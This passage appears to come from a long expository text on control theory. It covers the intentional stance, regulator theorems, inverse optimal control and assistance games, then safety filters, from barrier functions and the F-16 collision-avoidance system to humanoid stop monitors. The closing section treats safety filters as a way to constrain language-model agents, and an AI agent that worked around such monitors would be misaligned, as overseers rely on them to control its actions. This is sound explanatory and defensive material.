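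McCarthy tested this kind of description on the heating system in his own house. When the upstairs became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was wrong; the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the water, but a valve was stuck. McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that the example is partly a provocation. But even here, describing beliefs has one advantage, which is that "believes the room is too cold" applies equally to thermostats with quite different mechanisms.

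The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. Too many things seem to count as agents if all that's required is that their behaviour can be predicted from beliefs and goals.

Dennett (1981) addresses this objection in *True Believers*. We can predict an object's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. He holds that anything whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in quantity really is a believer. He excludes a lectern, even though we could describe it as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing it is already there, because that description predicts nothing we didn't already know.

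This answer works less well for a thermostat, since an engineer can also predict it without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replies that a system can have beliefs even if nobody needs the intentional stance to predict it. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle on Earth could predict us without it too, but they would miss a real pattern. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares by many different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market.

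Dennett also limits what a thermostat's beliefs can be about. Connected to other sensors and actuators, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state isn't specifically about heat. If it had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer other uses would fit its internal organisation. Dennett sees "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a person. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection that he attributes beliefs too easily, because the word "belief" implies very little when applied to a thermostat.

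### The internal model principle

Control theorists have proved that some controllers must contain a model of the disturbances they counteract, though philosophers can disagree about what a thermostat's states mean. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published this result, the internal model principle, in 1976. It applies to a linear plant subject to a class of persistent disturbances that a known linear equation generates. If a linear controller acting on the measured error drives that error to zero for every disturbance in the class, and still does so when the plant's parameters change slightly, it must contain a copy of the generating equation.

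A constant disturbance satisfies d' = 0. An integrator satisfies z' = e, where e is the error, so when the error is zero it follows the same equation, z' = 0. This is why the cruise control's integral term can keep supplying the 1500 N that the car needs on the 500 N hill after the error has gone, whereas a fixed offset would be right for only one hill.

The controller needs a different model for other kinds of disturbance. If the road rises and falls so that the hill's pull, d, swings between +500 and −500 N and back every 12.6 seconds, the pull obeys d'' = −0.25d. The earlier controller, with gains of 450 and 62.5, lets the speed swing by 0.8 m/s either way. Adding an oscillator that obeys z'' = −0.25z + e' to the controller removes the swing. If the hills then come every 10 seconds, the model no longer matches and some of the swing returns.

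The condition about changed parameters is essential. A controller that measures the hill and commands 1000 N plus the hill's pull can hold exactly 20 m/s without an integrator. But if the engine delivers 10% less force than commanded, the car goes only 17 m/s on the 500 N hill.

The principle requires a model of only the disturbance, not of the car's mass or drag. As with Dennett's thermostat, the integrator's value also fits more than one state of the world. With the weak engine, it would settle at 1667 N instead of 1500, and an engineer who subtracted the usual 1000 N for drag would wrongly infer that the hill pulls with 667 N.

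### Conant and Ashby's theorem

A more famous result seems to apply to every controller. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a regulator must make a model, and that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must model its environment.

Their theorem concerns a system with events S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. The probabilities of the events are fixed, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each event. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero when the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from S to R, so each event determines one action.

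To prove this, suppose that for some event an optimal regulator randomises between two actions with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards one of them would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Any actions it randomises between must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and discard the rest.

Suppose the weather is hot or cold, and the regulator keeps a room at 20 degrees by cooling on hot days and heating on cold ones. That rule is a mapping from weather to action, which is all that the theorem means by a model. It need not predict anything. There are several other gaps between the theorem and its title:

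- A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good air conditioners is optimal but is not a mapping. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex.
- The mapping can be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object. If heating produced 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator would always heat, and its actions would carry no information about the weather.
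- Low entropy means a constant outcome, whether or not it is a good one. A room that is always at 45 degrees has an entropy of zero.

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the title and summary of the original paper on the theorem are possibly the "most misleading" of any mathematics paper. Modeling usually means reconstructing something you can't see from incomplete information, and the theorem doesn't require a regulator to do that.

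### Repairs to the theorem

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment but keeps entropy as the objective. Wentworth instead adds an information bottleneck. The regulator receives data about the system, keeps only a summary, and later receives one of many possible tasks.

The factory pump shows how this can force a controller to keep a model. On the last day, running a pump that is faulty with probability b has an expected cost of 10b. If replacing the pump always costs 6, the controller needs to remember only whether b is above 0.6. But if the controller learns the price later, and it could be anything from 0 to 10, then for any two values of b there is some price at which the best actions differ. The smallest sufficient summary is then b itself, which is the controller's belief state. This result requires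 a wide enough range of later tasks and a controller that keeps no more information than it needs.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, need neither condition, but they change what "having a model" means. In their deterministic, discrete-time setting, an observer chooses which combined states of controller and plant count as good. The controller is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combined states that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that this holds exactly when the observer can ascribe beliefs to the controller that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

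Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat senses only whether the temperature has reached 19 or 21 degrees, and switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21. The thermostat and room then cycle through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. When the thermostat is on, the belief ascribed to it is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. When it is off, the ascribed belief is that the room is at 20 or 21.

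Suppose the thermostat is on and a minute passes without a signal. The room must have moved to 20 or 21, and the lack of a signal rules out 21. An ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at 20, but the thermostat remains in its "on" state, so its belief goes back to "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, provided that the new belief includes every state consistent with the evidence.

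The theorem covers all good regulators in this setting, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its ascribed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The two differ in how far their beliefs depend on their state, and the paper leaves a full account of that for later. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the controller, and that a different choice of R gives different beliefs. They describe the belief map as the set R "in disguise", so the theorem restates facts about regulation as facts about belief without showing that the controller contains anything extra.

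Richens and colleagues prove something more substantial about a much smaller class of agents. Their environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions, with transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. For every goal with up to n steps in sequence, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone with access to the policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

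√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, an optimal agent with n = 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent with a quarter of the best possible success rate reveals it to the same precision if n = 201.

In this method, an observer offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds with probability 0.7, and the robot must choose between aiming for more than k successes in 50 attempts and aiming for at most k. An optimal agent picks "more than k" when k is 34 or less and "at most k" when k is 35 or more, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switch at 35 as 35/50.

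Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it is optimal only for goals that its next action must achieve. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem shows that a general agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. It does not apply to a cruise control with one fixed task. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed environments.

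### Objectives that the controller cannot question

A controller normally gets its goal from outside. A driver sets the speed or a designer writes the cost function, and the controller has no way to detect that this goal is wrong. Stuart Russell criticises this arrangement in *Human Compatible* (2019), calling it the standard model and arguing that AI shares it with control theory, economics and statistics. A machine that optimises a fixed objective will pursue it even if the designer left something out, and a more capable machine will do so more effectively. For example, a cruise control that minimises only squared speed error will not slow down for the car in front.

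Control engineers have usually managed because their plants are narrow and they can change the cost function after seeing the results, as the designers of ACAS X did. This is harder when a machine can act in more ways than anyone can check beforehand.

One response is to infer the objective from behaviour. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost, a problem now called inverse optimal control. For a plant with one input, the main condition is that the loop transfer function L satisfies |1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, which means that feedback never amplifies a disturbance.

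Take the unstable plant from the section on adaptive control, x' = 3x + u, with u = −kx. If k minimises the integral of qx² + u², then

q = k² − 6k

A gain of 4 stabilises the plant, but it would be optimal only if q were −8, which would reward deviations from zero. The gain must be at least 6 to be optimal for any sensible cost of this form. The adaptive controller settled at a gain of 8 in one run and 6.6 in another, which correspond to q values of 16 and about 4. An observer who assumed both gains were optimal would infer that deviations mattered about four times as much in the first run, although the designer gave the controller the same goal both times.

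AI researchers took up the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell formulated in 2000. The basic difficulty is that many objectives fit the same behaviour. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. Richens and colleagues cite a result that the reward can be fully determined only from optimal policies in several environments. People also make mistakes, so a method that treats all their behaviour as optimal will infer that they intended those mistakes.

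In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The robot's controller represents its uncertainty by treating the objective as a hidden part of the state, and it learns about the objective from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

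Suppose an occupant is equally likely to want the room at 19 or 23 degrees, and the controller tries to minimize the expected squared difference between the room's temperature and the one the occupant wants. Without more information, the best setting is 21, with an expected squared difference of 4. Then the occupant opens a window. If people who want 19 degrees do this 60% of the time and people who want 23 do it 10% of the time, the probability that the occupant wants 19 rises to 0.86. The best setting falls to about 19.6, and the expected squared difference falls to about 2. An ordinary thermostat set to 21 would treat the open window as a disturbance and heat the room harder.

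As in dual control, the controller can also benefit from testing, which here means asking the occupant. The inference depends on the assumed 60% and 10%. An occupant who opened the window to let out smoke would get a colder room for no good reason. If the designer's list of possible objectives omits the real one, the controller will not find it, however much it observes. The designer of an assistance game therefore still makes a fixed assumption about whom to serve and what they might want, but no longer has to get the exact objective right in advance.

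### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects, which is a stricter test than feedback or predictability. In its example, a mouse on ice can choose to go left or right. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead and the mouse can learn this, it will change direction. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water will not change if the pipe becomes wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

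A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which no longer changes. The table below applies this test, and the feedback test of 1943, to some of the controllers described so far.

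| System | Acts on its error | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed throttle | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only if its design process counts |
| Adaptive controller for x' = ax + u | Yes | Yes if the input becomes weaker, no if its sign is reversed |
| Dual controller with a dial that may be wired backwards | Yes | Yes, after testing the dial |

The last two answers depend on what we call the policy. The dual controller changes which way it turns the dial, but its complete rule for choosing an action from any possible history of readings stays the same. If we call that rule the policy, the dual controller's policy is as fixed as the thermostat's.

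Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on which variables the modeller includes. It also has trouble with assistance games, where their algorithm merges the person and the robot into one agent because the two share an objective. The choice of variables is less of a problem when the question is specific. To predict what a robot will do after a motor fails, a modeller should leave out the designers, because they won't be there to change the policy. A modeller predicting what another round of training will produce should include the training process.

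## Safe sets, safety filters and backup controllers

An engineer can limit what a controller does without determining its goals or how it learned them. This is usually done with a safety filter, which passes the controller's proposed actions to the plant but replaces any action that would make failure unavoidable. To build one, the engineer has to work out which states still allow the plant to avoid failure.

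### The safe set of a braking car

The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is still moving at 20 m/s when it is 30 metres from the wall, it has not yet crashed, but no controller can prevent a crash. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

The safe set contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure for all future time. With d for the distance to the wall, v for the speed and a for the strongest braking, the car is in the safe set if

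d ≥ v²/(2a)

The proof about the European Train Control System used the same inequality as its invariant. A monitor that only checks whether the car has touched the wall acts too late to prevent the collision.

The safe set depends on the plant, its disturbances and the definition of failure, but not on the main controller, which drives the car in normal operation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that designers can therefore compute a filter once and use it with any number of task policies. The main controller can even be a neural network that nobody knows how to inspect.

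### A game against the worst disturbance

For more complicated plants, engineers can find the safe set by solving a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let g(x) be a margin, such as the distance to the wall, that is negative in failed states. The controller maximizes the smallest margin along the whole path, and the disturbance minimizes it. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin on the path from x when both play optimally. The safe set is the set of states where V is not negative.

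For the car without disturbances, V = d − v²/(2a), because that is the distance left once the car has stopped. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, V is −10, so the car would need another 10 metres to stop. Suppose a downhill slope can reduce the braking deceleration by up to 1 m/s². Under the worst disturbance, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40.

In discrete time the value function satisfies a recursion, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, use for a robot dog:

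V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

This resembles Bellman's recursion, with the worst moment in place of the sum of costs and the worst disturbance in place of the average. The designer has to supply bounds on the disturbance but no probabilities. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation that physicists first used in mechanics:

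min{ g − V, max over u of min over w of ∇V · f } = 0

The formula for the car passes this test. If the car brakes at a rate b, V changes at the rate −v + vb/a. This rate is zero under full braking, when b = a, and negative under weaker braking. Full braking therefore preserves the car's margin, and anything less reduces it.

Claire Tomlin, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry extended the game to hybrid systems in 2000, with aircraft and automated cars among their examples. In their version, the disturbance can also force a mode switch. Their procedure repeatedly removes states from which the disturbance can push the plant into an already removed state, by continuous motion or by a switch, before the controller can escape.

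Suppose rain can start at any moment and halve the car's braking to 2.5 m/s². The first round removes wet states with less than v²/5 metres to the wall and dry states with less than v²/10. At 20 m/s these distances are 80 and 40 metres. The second round removes a dry state at 60 metres, because rain could start at once and the car would then need 80 metres to stop. Dry and wet roads now have the same boundary, and a third round removes nothing. For some hybrid systems the rounds never end, as one would expect from the undecidability results.

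The main obstacle is again the curse of dimensionality. A grid with 100 points per dimension needs 10¹² cells for six state variables, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per cell. The practical limit of the grid method is about six continuous variables, according to Oh and colleagues, and the robot dog in their later paper has 36.

### Control barrier functions

A filter based on the value function can let the car hold its speed until it is 40 metres from the wall and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. The designer chooses a function h that is negative outside a set of states to stay in, and requires that

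h' ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive decay rate. The margin h may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it. If h starts positive, it can never fall below h(0)·e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

For the car, take h = d − v²/(2a) again. If the car brakes at a rate b, then h' = −v + vb/a, and the condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, h is 50 − 40 = 10. With γ = 1 per second, b must be at least 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s². If the main controller proposes holding the speed, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, and the car brakes at 2.5 m/s². If it proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. While h is positive or zero, the required braking never exceeds a, so the brakes can always deliver it.

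A larger γ makes the filter intervene later. At 20 m/s, it first requires braking 80 metres from the wall if γ is 0.5, 60 metres if γ is 1, and 45 metres if γ is 4. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) describe the constraint with a high γ as less restrictive but more "myopic".

With several control inputs, the filter looks for the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposal. For most mechanical plants the condition is linear in the inputs, so a computer can solve this small optimisation problem many times a second. Finding a suitable h is harder. Suppose the designer uses the distance d as h. The brakes affect d only through its second derivative, so the condition needs two decay rates instead of one. With both equal to 1, the condition becomes b ≥ 2v − d. At 20 metres and 20 m/s, this requires 20 m/s² of braking, four times the car's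 maximum. The standard theory behind such constraints assumes unlimited control inputs, so the designer has to check separately that the real ones are large enough.

### Predictive filters and the Simplex architecture

At each step, a predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan, such as full braking. If the simulated plant ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still short of the wall, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it carries out the backup plan, which it confirmed to be safe one step earlier. This method does not need a formula for the safe set. Some versions use model predictive control to search for a suitable backup plan. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) combines such planning with a barrier function and tests the result on four-legged and humanoid robots.

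The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses two complete controllers. A complex controller with good performance runs the plant most of the time. A switch gives control to a simple, thoroughly analysed controller when the plant is about to leave the region where the simple controller is certain to work. Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older and simpler control laws of the 747.

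That region is usually smaller than the safe set, because the safe set is defined using the best possible policy. If the backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 45 metres the car is still in the safe set, but this backup controller cannot stop it in time. The table shows how each method would respond to a main controller that always proposes to hold 20 m/s. The predictive filter checks its plan ten times a second.

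| Method | What the designer prepares | What happens to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | V for every state | Full braking from 40 m |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 | A valid h | Gentle braking from 60 m, then harder |
| Predictive filter | A model, a backup plan and safe end states | Full braking from about 40 m |
| Simplex, backup at 4 m/s² | A backup controller and the region where it works | Backup takes over at 50 m |

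### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The safety filter with the longest service record on a fast vehicle is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to field in 2014. It guards against crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

The main controller here is the pilot, and the system is a predictive filter with one fixed backup plan. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

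Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, which means it is descending at 125 m/s. A 5 g pull-up uses about 210 metres of height, so a pilot who wants a 1.5-second margin starts to pull up at about 400 metres. The system can wait until the aircraft is much lower, with some allowance for the roll and map errors, and an attentive pilot will normally have pulled up by then.

The late trigger is the main protection against unwanted activations. The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. They ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions because fighter pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose, and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Pilots can also override a recovery.

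By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and at least ten aircraft. In the best-known case, in 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft dived at more than 600 knots while the instructor radioed for a recovery, and the autopilot pulled it up. An unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system, but when the pilot was conscious, somebody has to judge whether they would have pulled up in time. A count of saves also leaves out the times the system took control unnecessarily, so it cannot by itself show how well the designers met their second requirement.

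### A wet road

A filter's guarantee, like the proof about the train, fails if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 80 metres to stop. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² calculates a margin of 10 metres when the car is 50 metres from the wall. It commands 2.5 m/s² at first but soon commands more than the tyres can supply, and the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

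One remedy is to assume the weakest braking the car might ever have. The filter's guarantee then holds in the rain, but the filter slows the car much too early on dry roads. Another remedy is to estimate the grip while driving. This brings back the problem of excitation from adaptive control, because measurements from a car that never brakes hard contain little information about how hard it can brake.

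A third approach, input-to-state safety, accepts a weaker guarantee. A disturbance may push the plant out of the chosen set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance, and the designer can tighten the constraint to compensate. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this to TOCABI, a humanoid that weighed 102 kg but was modeled at 96 kg. The filter enforced limits on foot contact, reach and distance to obstacles while the robot balanced on one leg and moved its hands, and while it followed a human operator's movements. The 6% error in mass is realistic, but much smaller than the error when a road has half the grip the model assumes.

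### Unwanted resting points

A filter can also keep a robot safe by bringing it to a standstill. Suppose a robot has to reach a point directly behind a round pillar, and its main controller always commands a velocity straight towards the goal. When the robot reaches the pillar, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into it, which in this case is all of it, so the robot stops for good. If it had approached slightly off centre, it would have slid round the pillar. With a flat wall or a corner in the way, it can get stuck from many more starting points.

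*Winning a Won Game* measures how a safety filter affects a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, that had to jump a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. The main controller could only walk in the right direction. With a filter that only avoided failure, the robot stayed safe in 85.6% of 1,000 runs but reached the far side in 0.8%.

Oh and colleagues then built the task into the safe set. Their method first finds the states on the far side in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely, and then the states from which it can reach those without failing. To keep the robot within this second set, the filter altered its walking commands so that it built up speed, crouched and jumped. The robot crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of runs. This is a large improvement, but the filter contains much of the skill that the main controller lacked, and a different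 target requires a new filter, so designers lose some of the separation between task and safety that made filters attractive.

### Internal states that grow without limit

Choi and colleagues describe a less visible failure. A barrier function constrains one quantity, and the rest of the plant's state may grow without limit while that quantity stays where it should. Their simplest example has three state variables:

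x₁' = x₂

x₂' = u

x₃' = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The safety requirement is that x₁ must not become negative. Without a filter, a standard linear controller brings all three variables to rest. The filter, with decay rates of 2 and 3, keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ at or above zero. Their sum is 3x₁ + x₂, so

x₃' ≥ x₃

and if x₃ starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. The main controller needed a negative value of 3x₁ + x₂ to bring x₃ down, and the filter prevents this. A filter that monitors only x₁ would report no problem.

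Control theorists call a plant minimum phase if its remaining variables settle down when the controller holds the chosen output at zero. Choi and colleagues adapted this condition to barrier functions, which keep a quantity at or above zero. Roughly, some feedback rule must stabilise the remaining variables by pushing them only in the one direction the constraint allows. If the last term in the third equation is −x₃ instead of x₃, the example meets the condition and the filter does no harm.

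Meeting the safety constraint isn't always enough. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, the filter had to keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary filter let the cart drift away. A controller designed to stabilise the cart's position also let it drift when the decay rate was set to 2, but succeeded when the rate was 10. When Choi and colleagues added a second input, they could put the safety constraint and a stability condition into the same optimisation problem. Their theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions and assume unlimited inputs, so the guarantees may not hold if a motor is too weak.

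### Learned filters and conformal thresholds

When a plant has too many variables to compute the value function on a grid, engineers can train a neural network to approximate it. In *Winning a Won Game*, one network learns the value, another learns the safest policy, and a third learns to choose the most harmful disturbance given the control input. The method needs only a simulator. But the theorems apply to the exact value function, and a trained network makes errors, especially in states that were rare in training.

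Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) deal with this in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* by measuring the network's errors while the filter runs. They use an adaptive version of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to put a range around a new prediction. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction requires data whose order does not matter, which is not true of successive moments in a robot's movement.

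At each step, their filter records how far the network overestimated the margin one step earlier. Suppose that 95% of the past overestimates were below 3 metres. The filter then blocks an action with a predicted margin of 2 metres and passes one with 4, leaving aside a small extra allowance. It also adjusts the percentage:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the rate the filter currently uses to set its allowance, and miss(t) is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.095 and makes the filter more cautious, while a step without a miss raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one step in twenty is a miss.

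The share of misses therefore approaches 5% in the long run, even if conditions change. If α(1) = 0.05, the share after T steps differs from 5% by at most 10.5/T. It could still be as high as 15.5% after 100 steps, but is at most about 6% after 1,000.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and it is much weaker than the original one. At ten decisions a second, a 5% rate allows a miss every two seconds on average. A miss means only that the network overestimated the margin by more than the allowance, not that a crash occurred. But the filter checks the network's prediction against a later calculation that uses the same network, so a consistent mistake about what is dangerous could go unnoticed. The method also does not certify the backup policy. In simulated driving tasks it led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, so it is a sensible addition to a learned filter,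 but it does not replace a proof.

### Training under a filter

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them may wreck the robot. A safety filter prevents this by blocking those actions during training. Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that filtering need not make the final policy perform worse, although many researchers had expected that it would, because the policy could never learn from the blocked actions.

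The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter replaces it with a safe one, and the robot carries out the replacement and receives the reward for it. Every policy therefore produces safe behaviour. The filter never alters a policy that is already safe, so every safe behaviour remains available. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best that any safe policy could achieve, and an algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in this one.

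The theorem has several conditions:

- The filter must be perfect. It must block every action that could lead out of the largest possible safe set, and pass every action that could not.
- Each training run must start inside the safe set.
- The dynamics and rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded.
- The same filter must remain in place after training.

Passing every safe action is as important as blocking unsafe ones. Suppose the car starts 80 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and should stop at the wall as quickly as possible. With a perfect filter, the best policy holds its speed for 2 seconds and brakes for 4. A filter that assumes the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² makes it brake for 8 seconds from the start, so it takes 2 seconds longer however much the policy is trained.

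Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. They could not compute a perfect filter, so they trained two approximate ones. The first checked only a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two standard methods that used no filter. The second simulated a stop before it passed each action, and it had no violations in five training runs on each task. The final policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, learning was also faster with the second filter, probably because the policy spent less time driving into walls.

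A policy trained this way may depend on its filter, because it gets the same reward for proposing a safe action as for proposing an unsafe one that the filter changes to that safe action. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) filters actions during training but also adds a reward for satisfying a barrier condition. The resulting policy let a Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter running. Running without the filter saves computation but removes the component that could have stopped the robot when the policy was wrong.

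### Tests on robots in 2025 and 2026

Most filters tried on robots use a simplified model of the machine. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) builds a barrier function h from camera images by solving Poisson's equation. The function is smooth, zero at the edge of every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter treats the robot as a point that can change velocity instantly, and a lower-level controller turns the chosen velocity into steps. On a G1 facing a moving obstacle, the filter prevented collisions, but h was briefly negative, so the robot entered a zone that the filter should, in theory, always keep it out of. A walking robot cannot change its velocity instantly, which probably explains much of this. A safety margin around the obstacle can compensate for such errors if the designer knows how large they get.

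A robot arm is easier to model, but every part of it can hit something, so *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) checks 30 points along a seven-jointed Franka arm. Its filter corrects the joint velocities 50 to 100 times a second, and re-solving the equation takes about 2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card.

The filter also needs the positions of obstacles. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one earlier humanoid filter got them from a headset and another assumed a known room layout, while two other humanoid projects used sensors on the robot. The robot in the 2026 study uses a depth camera on its body while an operator steers it. The operator also selects one object that the filter should not treat as an obstacle, because the robot could not press a switch if it had to keep away from every object.

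The number of trials is often small. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compares learned filters on a G1 that must walk past a bin, using the same ten arrangements of start, goal and bin for each filter. That makes the comparison fair, but even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%. For the jump over the gap, *Winning a Won Game* shows a successful attempt by a real Go2 but gives success rates only for the simulation.

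The red emergency button on an industrial robot cuts the power, but a humanoid without power falls over, according to *Knowing Their Limits*, a September 2026 news article from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. A humanoid therefore needs a backup controller that brings it to a stable standing position, and even that can be dangerous if somebody is standing next to it. The article reports that the university and Siemens developed a monitor, PRISM, that detects when a robot can stop safely.

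The paper behind the article is Sun, Pan and colleagues' *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The researchers recorded a G1 as it picked up an object from a conveyor, carried it away and put it down. They then loaded states from these recordings into a simulator, triggered the stop in each one, and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome, collecting extra examples where its predictions were worst. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up the object or putting it down.

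On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70% of the safe ones. If 350 of 1,000 states are unsafe, it misses about 21 and raises 195 false alarms. The labels came from simulated stops, so these figures do not measure how often the real robot would have stopped safely. In simulation, higher floor friction reduced the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data.

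Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial safety level, because a stricter threshold raises the share of unsafe states it recognises above 99%. At that threshold, in simulation, it also rejects 38% of the safe states. The SIL 2 claim goes too far because that level allows a safety function to fail in at most one in a hundred of the cases where it is needed, and this limit covers the sensors, the computer and the stop itself as well as the prediction. The monitor does not yet trigger the stop on its own, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work.

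## Safety filters for language-model agents

A language-model agent pursues a goal by calling tools. The model reads the task and the results so far, then chooses a call, such as reading a file or buying an item, and the surrounding software executes it. In control terms, the model is the controller, the tool call is the control input, and the text that comes back is the measurement. The plant is whatever the call acts on, such as a road, a shop or a file system.

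Nobody can inspect a language model well enough to predict what it will do, and its owner may replace it within months. A safety filter may still be possible, because the safe set depends on the plant and not on the main controller. When a model steers a physical machine, engineers can put an ordinary barrier-function filter between its commands and the actuators, as *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. But a shop or a file system has no equations of motion from which to compute a safe set, so engineers need another way to model it before they can filter an agent's purchases or deletions.

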